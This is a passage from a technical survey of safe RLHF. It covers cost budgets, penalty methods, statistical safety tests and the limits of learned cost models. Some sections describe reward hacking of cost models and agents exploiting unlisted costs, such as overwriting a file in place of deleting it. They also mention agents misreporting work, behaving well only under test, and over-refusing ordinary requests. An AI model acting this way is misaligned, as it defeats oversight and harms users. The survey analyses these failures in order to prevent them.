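where N is the number of comparisons. Raising B from 1 to 3 makes the numerator 43 times as large, so keeping the same error takes about 1,800 times as many comparisons. When two scores are far apart, annotators almost always choose the same response, and their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee covers the average over a fixed prompt distribution and does not extend to distribution shift.

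### The price of offline estimation

Offline methods learn about costs only from the responses in their data, which usually come from the reference model, but training can make rare responses common. Huang and colleagues used β = 0.1, at which one extra point of r − λc multiplies a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Suppose the reference model gives a response once in 10,000 samples, and that response scores one point more than every alternative. It would make up 69% of the optimal policy's output, but 128 responses sampled from the reference model for that prompt would have only a 1.3% chance of including it.

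Errors in the cost model also grow as the policy moves away from the reference. Huang and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall in safety by

ε·( 1 + √( E_ref[ (π/π_ref)² ] ) ) / √2

where ε is the typical error in the difference between two reference responses' safety scores. If the policy has not moved, the bound is 1.4ε. If it has moved all its probability onto responses that the reference model gave 0.1% of the time, keeping their relative frequencies, the bound is 23ε. The close match between predicted and measured safety in their experiment suggests that training stayed near responses the samples covered, but the measurement used the same cost model, so it could not reveal that model's errors.

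*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* also offers an online version that adds a bonus for responses the data cover poorly and collects new human preferences about them. The online version's error bound no longer depends on the coverage of the original dataset, but people have to label responses throughout training. PPO and GRPO also sample from the current policy at every step, which takes more computation but lets the cost model score the new policy's own responses.

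## Is a budget on average cost a hard safety limit?

A budget on average cost is not a hard safety limit. If one response in five has a cost of +4 and the other four have a cost of −1 each, the average is (4 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = 0, so the model meets a budget of zero even though a fifth of its responses are harmful. The lower the cost of the safe responses, the more harmful responses the budget allows. If every safe response had a cost of −10, up to 71% of responses could have a cost of +4 without exceeding the budget.

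Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". For example, when they fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, its average cost was −6.92, well within a budget of zero, yet the same cost model scored 23% of the fine-tuned model's responses as unsafe.

Another experiment started training from a model whose average cost was already under budget, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with an average constraint did not make this model safer. This is expected from the multiplier rule, which lowers λ whenever average cost is below the budget.

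A budget on average cost is a hard limit only when costs can never be negative and the budget is exactly zero. Nothing can then offset a violation, so the average stays within budget only if violations never happen.

The table applies several stricter measures to the five responses from the first example. Each measure has a limit of zero.

| Measure | Value | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0 | Yes |
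| Average cost, counting safe responses as 0 | 0.8 | No |
| Average over the worst 20% (CVaR) | 4 | No |
| Highest single cost | 4 | No |

### Counting only the violations

Peng and colleagues propose rectified policy optimisation (RePO), which replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). A safe response then has a cost of zero, however safe it is. The average of these rectified costs is zero only if the model never gives a harmful response.

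No policy can have a negative average violation, so there is no strictly feasible policy and strong duality may fail. RePO therefore does not use an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. Its penalty weight can only rise:

λ ← min( λ + α · average of max(C, 0), λ_max )

Here α is a learning rate and λ_max caps the weight. In practice, the program splits each batch by safety, training the model on reward alone for safe responses and on (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ) for unsafe ones.

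Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Model | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

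The last two columns are not directly comparable because GPT-4 judged a partly different set of prompts. RePO was safer than Safe RLHF by both measures, and the reward model also scored it as more helpful. But GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe.

It is less certain how much of the gain comes from rectifying the costs. On Llama, RePO also reached a much lower average cost, so a stricter average budget might have produced some of the same improvement. On Alpaca, the average costs were close, so the fall in unsafe responses from 9.4% to 3.9% is stronger evidence that rectification helps. However, the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was a model Dai and colleagues had already released, so other differences in training may have contributed.

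### Exact penalties and what "certifiable" covers

The fixed penalty in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, described earlier, rectifies the average instead of each response. Training maximises

J_R − κ · max( 0, J_C − d )

with a fixed weight κ. (The paper writes this weight as λ.) In the opening example the average is exactly on budget, so the penalty is zero and the harmful fifth goes unpunished. The researchers acknowledge that their objective enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample. They argue that a limit on every response would make training chase the single worst violation, which they consider brittle.

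The attraction of this penalty is that a finite weight can enforce the budget exactly. Let P* be the best reward within the budget and λ* the optimal multiplier. By strong duality, a policy that exceeds the budget by v can earn a reward of at most P* + λ*v. After the penalty, its score is at most

P* − (κ − λ*)·v

If κ is larger than λ*, this is less than P*, so the best policy must be within budget. Penalties with this property are called exact.

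*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which applied the idea to PPO, states that κ need only be at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. Setting κ equal to that multiplier can leave ties, though. In the chat example without a KL penalty, λ* is 6, and at κ = 6 every compliance rate from 20% upwards has the same score, including rates that break the budget.

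The penalty needs its sharp corner at the budget to keep the best policy from exceeding it. A squared penalty, κv², barely penalizes a small excess, so the best policy in the same example exceeds the budget by 6/(2κ), which is 0.03 at κ = 100 and 0.003 at κ = 1,000. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as their weight goes to infinity.

The designer does not know λ* in advance. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved for a class of control problems that some finite penalty always enforces safety and that larger penalties do not harm the optimum. However, they note that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

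The main theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* avoids this difficulty by letting policies exceed the budget by a small amount ε. If rewards are at most R_max, a penalty weight of at least R_max/ε is enough. A policy more than ε over budget would then lose more than R_max to the penalty and score below zero. A feasible policy incurs no penalty, and the proof assumes its average reward is non-negative, so it scores higher. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the weight must be twice as large.

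This guarantee can require very large weights. In the chat example, R_max is 10, so the theorem requires a weight of 10,000 to limit the excess to 0.001, although any weight above 7.39 would remove the excess entirely. With a weight of 30, the largest the researchers report testing, the theorem limits the excess to 0.33. That limit is uninformative because the example model's average cost can never exceed 0.1.

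"Certifiable" therefore refers only to the average cost that a particular classifier assigns to a policy that maximises the objective exactly. The certificate does not cover individual responses, classifier mistakes or a policy that PPO has only roughly optimised.

In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the new model's win rate against Safe RLHF was 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. The researchers had also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled examples, so they can't attribute the improvement to the penalty alone, and they leave testing the penalty separately to future work.

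The experiment with a penalty weight of 30 also departs from the theory. All the plotted responses fell on the safe side of the threshold, but many became much less helpful. An exact penalty should have the same optimum at any sufficiently large weight, so the loss of helpfulness suggests that training did not find the optimum. This is likely because, according to *CSPO*, large penalties amplify noise in the gradients and can make a policy too cautious.

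The paper does offer a guarantee for single responses, but it applies at run time. The program generates several candidates and penalises each for its own excess cost. If at least one candidate is safe and the weight is large enough, the selected response's cost, again as scored by the classifier, exceeds the threshold by at most ε.

### Limits that apply in every state

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a budget makes sense for a robot's or vehicle's battery use or wear, but that no number of collisions with people is acceptable. They also object that the usual budget of 25 in simulated tasks is a tuning setting that gets mistaken for a statement of what safety requires. They set the budget to zero and use costs that are never negative, so the average constraint becomes a hard one.

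A budget of zero is hard to train with because measured cost is never negative, so the ordinary Lagrange multiplier can rise but never fall. According to Wagner and colleagues, Lagrangian methods in this setting tend to produce policies that are either unsafe or too cautious to do the task.

A different problem with CPO is that it can keep an agent away from reward the agent could earn safely. Suppose an agent can earn reward only in a room where one of two actions is dangerous. While the agent still sometimes takes the dangerous action, CPO reduces cost in the fastest way, which is to make the agent stop entering the room. The agent's probability of entering then never rises, even though a safe action is available inside.

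SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction, which leaves room to learn the safe action. For a finite set of states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that, as the number of updates goes to infinity, an idealised version converges to zero cost if any zero-cost policy exists, and to the best reward among such policies. For the practical version, they prove that a sufficiently small step lowers the cost unless the cost gradient is zero, and that it does not lower the reward if the reward and cost gradients are suitably aligned.

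Enforcing a limit in every state also requires deciding how large the penalty should be in each one. In the chat example, complying with a hazardous prompt earns 6 points more than refusing. If complying with a second type of prompt earns only 2 points more, and compliance must stay at 5% or less on both types, the first type needs a multiplier of 8.94 and the second needs 4.94. With a shared multiplier of 8.94, compliance on the second type falls to 0.1%, far lower than the limit requires. With a shared multiplier of 4.94, compliance on the first type is 74%.

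Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train a neural network to output a separate multiplier λ(x) for each state x. Earlier multiplier networks oscillated badly, partly because an overshoot in one state spread to similar states. Their method, ALaM, first calculates a target for each sampled state:

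target = max( 0, λ(x) + ρF(x) )

F(x) is the expected future cost from that state, and ρ is a penalty factor that grows when violations are too large. The program fits the network to these targets by ordinary regression. It also adds a squared penalty to the policy's objective, so the policy responds to a violation before the multiplier has adjusted.

In eight simulated tasks, ALaM had the best overall balance of reward and cost among eight methods. Its multipliers were high around obstacles, and the area where they were high widened as the robot moved faster and needed more room to brake.

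The convergence proof, however, assumes that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy. The earlier robot-and-gate example shows that this assumption can fail. The researchers also relaxed the limit in their experiments from F(x) ≤ 0 to F(x) ≤ 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. If each violation has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, this tolerance allows a 10% chance of an immediate violation, or a certain violation 230 steps in the future.

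*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, avoids the unstable network by using an exact penalty with one weight for all states. In theory, the weight only has to exceed the largest multiplier that any state needs. As with other large exact penalties, the drawback is that states that need little penalty get the full weight whenever they violate the limit.

### Controlling the tail of the cost distribution

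A CVaR limit that keeps the average cost of the worst 5% of responses at or below zero allows no more than 5% of responses to be harmful. Harmless responses can still offset harmful ones within that 5%. For instance, 1% of responses could score +20 if the other 4% scored −5.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RAD, which compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. It sorts each model's responses by cost and compares them rank by rank, starting with the worst response from each. If the new model is at least as safe at every rank, its costs are lower in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. This means the new model doesn't exceed any cost threshold more often than the reference model does.

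Full dominance is difficult to optimise, so RAD uses a softer condition:

∫ w(q) · max( 0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q) ) dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed, so Q(0.95) marks the start of the worst 5%. The integral adds up the improvements over the reference model, and κ is now the total improvement required. The weights w(q) determine how much each rank counts. They can be equal for all responses, or they can be CVaR weights, which count only the worst ones. Training estimates the quantiles from sampled responses, smooths the comparison to give it a usable gradient, and adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to meet the condition.

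The condition ignores ranks where the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model has the five costs from the opening example, and training lowers the cost of each of the four safe responses from −1 to −13.5 but raises the cost of the harmful one from +4 to +9. With equal weights, the total improvement is 0.8 × 12.5 = 10, which meets a requirement of κ = 10 even though the worst response has become more harmful. With all the weight on the worst fifth, the improvement is zero and the model fails the requirement.

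Chittepu and colleagues account for this by guaranteeing that the chosen risk measure falls by at least κ minus the weighted amount by which the new model is worse. They report that this weighted amount typically approaches zero as training converges.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts and responses with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The reference model's average cost was about zero, so they set RAD's required improvement to 10 and Safe RLHF's budget to −10. The table gives the share of test responses that the cost model scored as safe, averaged over three runs.

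| Training | Safe responses | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | under 1 point |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | under 1 point |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 5 points |
| RAD, weight near a single quantile | 88% | 10 points |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | under 1 point |

Four other weightings, which all put more weight on higher costs, scored between 94% and 96%. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so comparing the whole distribution did not help by itself, and the gain came from emphasising the high-cost tail.

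In exchange, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and gave less helpful responses, according to the reward model. Its safe responses were not as far below the harm threshold, but fewer responses exceeded it. The same cost model was used for training and evaluation, so 97% is not an independent measure of safety, and it still leaves 3% of responses harmful.

### The case for soft constraints

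Some researchers defend soft constraints because hard ones can remove the learning signal. For example, training might multiply the reward by a gate that is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one. Without a safety penalty, the chat model complies with 99.75% of hazardous prompts. If GRPO starts from that model and samples eight responses to a hazardous prompt, only 2% of groups will contain a refusal. Every response in the other groups earns zero, so the model learns nothing from them. A graded cost would at least favour the less harmful responses.

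*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, recommends a smooth gate for this reason. The gate multiplies the bonus for good behaviour by f·σ(f), where f measures how correct the answer is, so a wrong answer earns no bonus and a partly correct one earns some. According to the paper, a gate that is too strict on a very hard task can leave the model with no reward to start from.

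Other evidence favours a hard gate. *H²R* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and gave credit for reasoning steps only when the answer was correct. Accuracy was 45.7% with this hard gate, 41.3% with a soft gate that gave wrong answers partial credit, and 39.1% with no gate. Partial credit gave the model something to learn from, but the model also learned to earn credit for wrong answers, 18.7% of which still received high scores for reasoning.

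These experiments gate on correctness rather than harm. Their results may disagree depending on how often the model passes the gate at the start of training, because a hard gate discards little of the training signal when many responses pass but almost all of it when very few do.

The dispute also mixes two questions. Whether a soft penalty trains a model better depends on the gradients, while whether the model will stay within a limit in deployment depends on everything it might do there. A developer can accept the whole argument for soft penalties in training and still need a hard limit in deployment. A hard gate in training does not provide that limit either. H²R's gate gave no credit for wrong answers, yet the model still answered more than half of the problems incorrectly.

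*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reaches a similar view from control engineering. It considers soft constraints suitable for exploration in simulation, preferences and recoverable violations. Hard constraints suit cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or an aircraft exceeding its attitude limits, but they need accurate models and make the system more cautious. The review recommends combining soft penalties during training with hard filters at run time.

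### Why training alone can't rule out a response

A language model chooses each token with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities and never outputs exactly zero. A fine-tuned model can therefore still give any response that the original model could. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* with a rule against the word "bad". Fine-tuning on text without that word makes it rarer but not impossible, and so does training with PPO or DPO.

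A stronger penalty reduces the probability of a harmful answer but doesn't make it zero. In the chat example with its KL penalty, raising λ to 20 cuts compliance to about one in 1.2 million hazardous prompts. Over a million such prompts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is still 56%. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves a related result for agents trained with a reward for keeping some randomness in their actions. For any risk level δ above zero, a finite penalty can keep the agent's risk below δ, but this gives up strict safety.

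Developers can make some responses impossible by changing how the model generates text. For example, removing the token "bad" at every step ensures that it never appears. But this also distorts the probabilities of the permitted responses, and a response can be harmful without containing that token. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness, but the chosen response may still be unsafe for some prompts.

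*BarrierSteer* (2026) steers a model's internal activity towards regions that a classifier has learned to treat as safe, but states that this gives no worst-case guarantee. Safety data are finite, there are too many possible responses to check, and text can turn out harmful even when the internal state looked safe. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) replaces its hard constraints with soft penalties because enforcing them exactly on a neural network is infeasible.

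Kim and colleagues instead add a step after training. The program generates a response, checks it against the rule, and tries again until one passes. Training still matters, because it determines how many attempts this takes. The average is 1.03 attempts if 97% of responses pass, and 100 attempts if 1% pass.

The guarantee now comes from the check. It is exact for a rule that a program can test, such as a forbidden word, but only as reliable as the classifier when the rule requires a judgement, such as whether an output is harmful. *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026) proposes the same approach for AI systems in general, using training to make bad outcomes less likely and the surrounding software to make the worst ones impossible.

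## How far can the measured cost be trusted?

A Lagrange multiplier responds to a measured cost, which can differ from actual harm in three ways. The measurement may come from too few responses (sampling error), the cost model may score responses incorrectly (cost-model error), or the measurement may leave out a harm (omission). Statistical methods can bound sampling error, but there is no general bound for the other two, and training tends to make cost-model error worse.

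### Sampling error and HC-RLHF

Suppose the costs of a policy's responses have a standard deviation of 10. The average over 100 responses then has a standard error of 1, so a policy with a true average cost of +0.5 will appear to meet a budget of zero about 31% of the time. The risk of wrongly passing a policy grows if a developer tests many versions of a model on the same prompts and keeps one that passes, because this partly selects for versions whose measured costs are low by chance.

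Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, designed a method called HC-RLHF to control this error. It sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately strict constraint:

(average cost) + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

Here τ is the cost budget. K is larger when the training batch or the set-aside sample is small. When training ends, the model answers the m prompts it has not seen, and the program calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

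U = (sample average) + t·s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the sampled costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the developer accepts a failure probability δ of 10%, t is about 1.28. With 4,000 prompts, the number used in the main experiments, and a standard deviation of 10, U is 0.20 above the sample average. The program returns the model only if U ≤ τ. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

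With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure does not return a model whose true average cost exceeds τ. It can return such a model only if U falls below the true average, which happens at most a fraction δ of the time. With δ = 0.1, this does not mean that any returned model is 90% likely to be within budget. If a developer tests ten over-budget models, each on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%.

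The t-test also assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples unless a few costs are extreme. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption, but it requires a known range of costs and gives a wider margin. For costs between −20 and 20, the margin is 0.68 instead of 0.20.

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. The cost model scored at least 97% of each model's responses as safe. They also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the two larger models with Safe RLHF versions on 100 prompts, and the smallest model followed a similar pattern.

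| Model | Helpfulness: win / tie / lose | Harmlessness: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 55 / 15 / 30 | 46 / 25 / 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 / 14 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |

The harmlessness leads are at most about two standard errors, and they may come from the stricter training constraint rather than the final test. With the published settings (a batch of 128 responses and a standard deviation of 10), the constraint requires an average cost about 5 points below the budget, so Safe RLHF with a budget of −5 would have been a closer comparison.

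In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama3.2-3B once with each method at each of five budgets. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met budgets of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. They also ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with a budget of zero, and it never returned an over-budget model. Every candidate passed the safety test, so these runs did not show whether the test can reject an over-budget one.

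The guarantee assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and that the cost model is correct. Chittepu and colleagues warn that after deployment, harmful prompts may become more common or users may rephrase them to avoid detection. The cost model matters because the test bounds the average score, not the average harm. The assumption that it is correct is especially weak here because the researchers trained it on harm rankings alone, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that fix its zero point, so a budget of zero has no clear meaning in terms of harm.

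### The rule of three

A simpler calculation applies when testers count harmful events and find none. If each trial has probability p of a harmful event, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The 30 runs of HC-RLHF without a failure therefore only put an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate, which is just enough to be consistent with the promised 10%. This bound also assumes that the runs were independent, but the researchers drew their training sets by resampling the same data.

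| Trials without a harmful event | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

If a model gives no harmful answers in n independent tests, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of harmful answers at about 3/n. A model that passes 3,000 tests could therefore still give 1,000 harmful answers per million similar prompts. The rule assumes that testers recognise every harmful answer. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

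### Why training finds the cost model's mistakes

Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF to compare models from different rounds. On test data, it ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and matched the human safety label on 85.83% of responses. Some of the errors reflect disagreement between annotators, which no model could remove. The first-round cost model had matched 95.62% of labels. Later models matched fewer, perhaps because red-teaming had added harder cases.

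These figures describe responses already sampled, and training changes which responses the policy gives. In the chat example, suppose that one compliant answer in a hundred is written in an unusual style and the cost model scores it 0 instead of 1. The cost model still correctly scores about 99.5% of the reference model's responses to hazardous prompts. But the misscored answers receive the full reward of 10 with no penalty, so training multiplies their odds against refusal by e⁶, or about 403.

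| Response to a hazardous prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50% | 16% |
| Compliance the cost model detects | 49.5% | 20% |
| Compliance it misses | 0.5% | 64% |

The measured average cost is 0.02, exactly on budget, while the true average is 0.084. Because the policy looks safer than it is, the multiplier settles at 5.76, below the 7.39 that a correct cost model would require. A larger multiplier would not solve the problem, because even if it eliminated all detected compliance, 80% of the responses would be undetected compliance. A larger KL weight would reduce the effect, and a real training run might never discover such a rare style.

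The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a general pattern in which strong enough optimisation leads a policy to systematically exploit small flaws in its score. It concludes that developers need both to limit how far the policy moves and to make the score more reliable.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured the effect without further training. They sampled up to 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 adversarial prompts, discarded those a safety filter rejected, and returned the remaining response with the highest reward. The reward model was the helpfulness model released with Safe RLHF, and a separate classifier judged whether the returned response was safe.

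The share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate per prompt to 13.4% with 256. In most of the unsafe cases with 256 candidates, a safe candidate was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward. When a different reward model chose from the same candidates, the unsafe share fell to 6.8%. The harm from a filter's mistakes therefore depends partly on whether the reward model favours them.

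Wachi and colleagues also prove that staying close to the filtered reference distribution limits this amplification, though it doesn't reduce the share of unsafe responses already in that distribution. The limit can also be loose. If 1% of accepted responses are unsafe and the average squared probability ratio (the quantity in Huang and colleagues' offline bound) is 2, selection could raise the unsafe share to about 11%.

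Cost models can also overstate harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that ranking forces the Safe RLHF cost model to treat one of two harmless answers as worse, and gives examples where the model penalised particular terms regardless of context. The safety labels partly correct for the ranking problem, since they push the scores of both harmless answers below zero. But when the model still scores a harmless answer as harmful, the multiplier discourages that answer, and the policy may learn to refuse ordinary requests.

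### Keeping a score within its useful range

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to limit this kind of exploitation. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one score for how closely its wording matched a human reply and another for whether it had the same intent. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human judgement. As training raised either score, this average first rose and then fell. They call the turning point the proxy point.

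Their best version kept the model as close as possible to the original while multipliers held both scores at their proxy points. The multipliers could become negative, which let them pull a score back down if it went too high. This version outperformed ordinary PPO, even though the researchers gave PPO ten preliminary runs to find good fixed weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. Targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. The proxy points also depended on each other, and targets found for both scores together worked better than targets found separately.

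A lower measured cost isn't always safer. A very strict harm budget makes training rely more heavily on the cost model, possibly beyond the range where its scores still track harm. But finding that range requires some access to the true objective, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later tested the method with a learned reward model and still needed a trusted "gold" model to find the proxy point.

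*IR³* (2026) applies a multiplier to an estimate of reward hacking, raising the penalty when the estimate exceeds a ceiling. The method is meant to keep hacking below the ceiling once training converges, but it limits only the hacking that the estimate captures.

### Retraining on the new policy's responses

A developer can also retrain the cost model on responses from the latest policy, as Safe RLHF does in each round. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how retraining can backfire. In one experiment, a model's answer to a mathematics problem counted as a success only if it was correct and in the required format. A separate checker scored the format. The researchers measured the checker's AUC, the probability that it scores a random success higher than a random failure.

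Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%. Nearly all the remaining failures were then wrong answers in the right format, which a format checker can't distinguish from successes. Its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, close to chance, although it still caught 99.5% of badly formatted answers. If q is the share of failures with the right format, even a perfect format checker has an AUC of only

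(1 − q)·1 + q·½ = 1 − q/2

A developer who interpreted the drop as a sign that the checker was broken would retrain it on fresh samples that contained almost no format errors. In a separate test on ECG data, this kind of retraining made the checker worse at detecting failures and let more constraint violations through. Keeping examples of those failures in the retraining data prevented this. For a harm model, this means keeping old harmful responses in the retraining data even after the policy has stopped producing them, and testing the model on them separately.

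### Rankings understate extreme costs

A budget limits the average cost, so it matters how much worse the bad outcomes are. Suppose nine episodes each have a true cost of 10 and a tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, over a budget of 20. A learned cost model with its threshold at zero might score the nine at −1 and the tenth at +3. These scores rank and label every episode correctly, but they average −0.6, so the policy appears to be within budget.

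Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that Bradley-Terry cost models often fail to capture the heavy tail of very bad episodes in true costs, because the training tends to produce a more symmetric distribution. They attribute the heavy tail to accidents that lead to further accidents. For example, a robot that hits an obstacle is more likely to hit another soon afterwards.

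Their remedy changes the loss for an unsafe episode from −log σ(C) to −log σ(C − δ), where δ is now a positive margin called the dead zone. This pushes the scores of unsafe episodes further above the threshold. They compared it with Safe RLHF's cost-learning method on six simulated robot tasks, and used PPO-Lagrangian with access to the true cost as a benchmark. The table gives the true average cost of the final policies on the three navigation tasks.

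| Task | Budget | Trained on true cost | Ordinary learned cost | Dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 37.51 |

The dead-zone policies met the budget in all six tasks, while policies trained on the ordinary learned cost exceeded it in five. Part of this success came from new labels collected during training, which the method uses to adjust δ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. Without them, the true cost exceeded the budget on Goal (22.70) and Push (37.48). Li and colleagues also assume that the labels contain no mistakes.

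The method was also tested on a small language model, where a judge model preferred its responses for harmlessness slightly more often than Safe RLHF's. But a dead zone gives the cost model no information about how severe each harm is. A Bradley-Terry score reflects how reliably annotators call one response worse than another. Nearly all annotators would rate both an insult and working instructions for a poison as worse than a polite answer, so the two could receive similar scores even though the instructions could do far more damage.

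### Harms that the measurement leaves out

If no training response contains a particular harm, or nobody labels it as harmful, the measured cost shows no violation and the multiplier does not respond. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the framework behind HC-RLHF, states that the framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

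A sample of prompts can easily miss rare harms. If one prompt in 100,000 could lead to a particular harm, a set of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. Other harms appear in the data, but labellers miss them. A labeller without medical training might, for instance, mark a plausible but dangerous drug dose as safe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that labellers may choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and notes that its own experiments do not capture this problem.

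Limiting one harm can also encourage another. Suppose an agent must free disk space and incurs a cost of 1 for deleting a file without permission. Deleting the file earns a reward of 10, overwriting it with an empty one earns 9, and stopping to ask earns 4. With no penalty, the agent prefers to delete. With a penalty of λ = 7.39 per unit of cost, deletion is worth only 2.61, but overwriting is still worth 9 because nobody listed it as a cost. The agent therefore prefers to overwrite the file, and the user still loses its contents even though the measured cost is zero.

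Whether a harm can be measured as a cost depends largely on what the record of an episode contains. Thomas and colleagues point out that users must be able to recognise bad behaviour but need not know how often a policy will produce it. They applied their method to simulated insulin treatment, where the record includes blood sugar. The standard algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. Their algorithm never proposed such a treatment in 200 trials.

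For capable agents, the record is sometimes sufficient and sometimes not:

| Harm | Can training measure it as a cost? |
|---|---|
| Using files or accounts without permission | Yes, if the software logs every route to them |
| Sending private data to outsiders | Partly: a filter may miss paraphrased or encoded data |
| Misreporting its own work | Only if a checker can establish what the agent did |
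| Leaving a flaw that causes damage months later | Only if a test can find the flaw during training |
| Behaving well only when it detects a test | Not if it recognises every measured episode as a test |
| Causing a rare catastrophe | Not from real examples, which would be too dangerous to produce |

Developers can sometimes measure an event that comes before the harm, instead of the harm itself. An agent that switches off logging may have done no damage yet, but the action is easy to count and often precedes something worse. A budget on that event limits the later harm only if the agent has no other way to cause it. Simulations can supply the missing examples of catastrophes, though an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently outside it.

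## Why can a constraint met in training fail on new inputs?

A constraint met in training can fail on new inputs because it limits the average cost over the training distribution, and the best policy's average cost is usually right at that limit.

### Why training leaves no margin

The best feasible policy π* and the optimal multiplier λ* satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

λ*·( J_C(π*) − d ) = 0

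Under strong duality, no policy can raise the Lagrangian at λ* above P*, the best reward within the budget. The Lagrangian's value for π* is P* − λ*(J_C(π*) − d), so the product λ*(J_C(π*) − d) can't be negative. It can't be positive either, because λ* is at least zero and π* is within budget, so it must be zero.

If λ* is above zero, J_C(π*) must equal d. In the chat example, λ* is 7.39, so the best policy has an average cost of exactly 0.02. The best policy's average cost can be below d only if λ* is zero, as with the two-legged walker that met its torque limit without any penalty.

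Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, prove a similar result for what they call tempting problems, in which some policy that breaks the budget earns more reward than the best feasible one. In these problems, the best feasible policy uses its whole budget. If it had any left over, the agent could follow the tempting policy in a small fraction of episodes and earn more reward while staying within budget, so the original policy would not have been the best. They conclude that an optimal policy is vulnerable because it sits on the safety boundary.

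Training runs rarely end exactly on the budget, but any margin is an unintended result of imperfect optimisation, and better optimisation would remove it.

### When the mix of prompts changes

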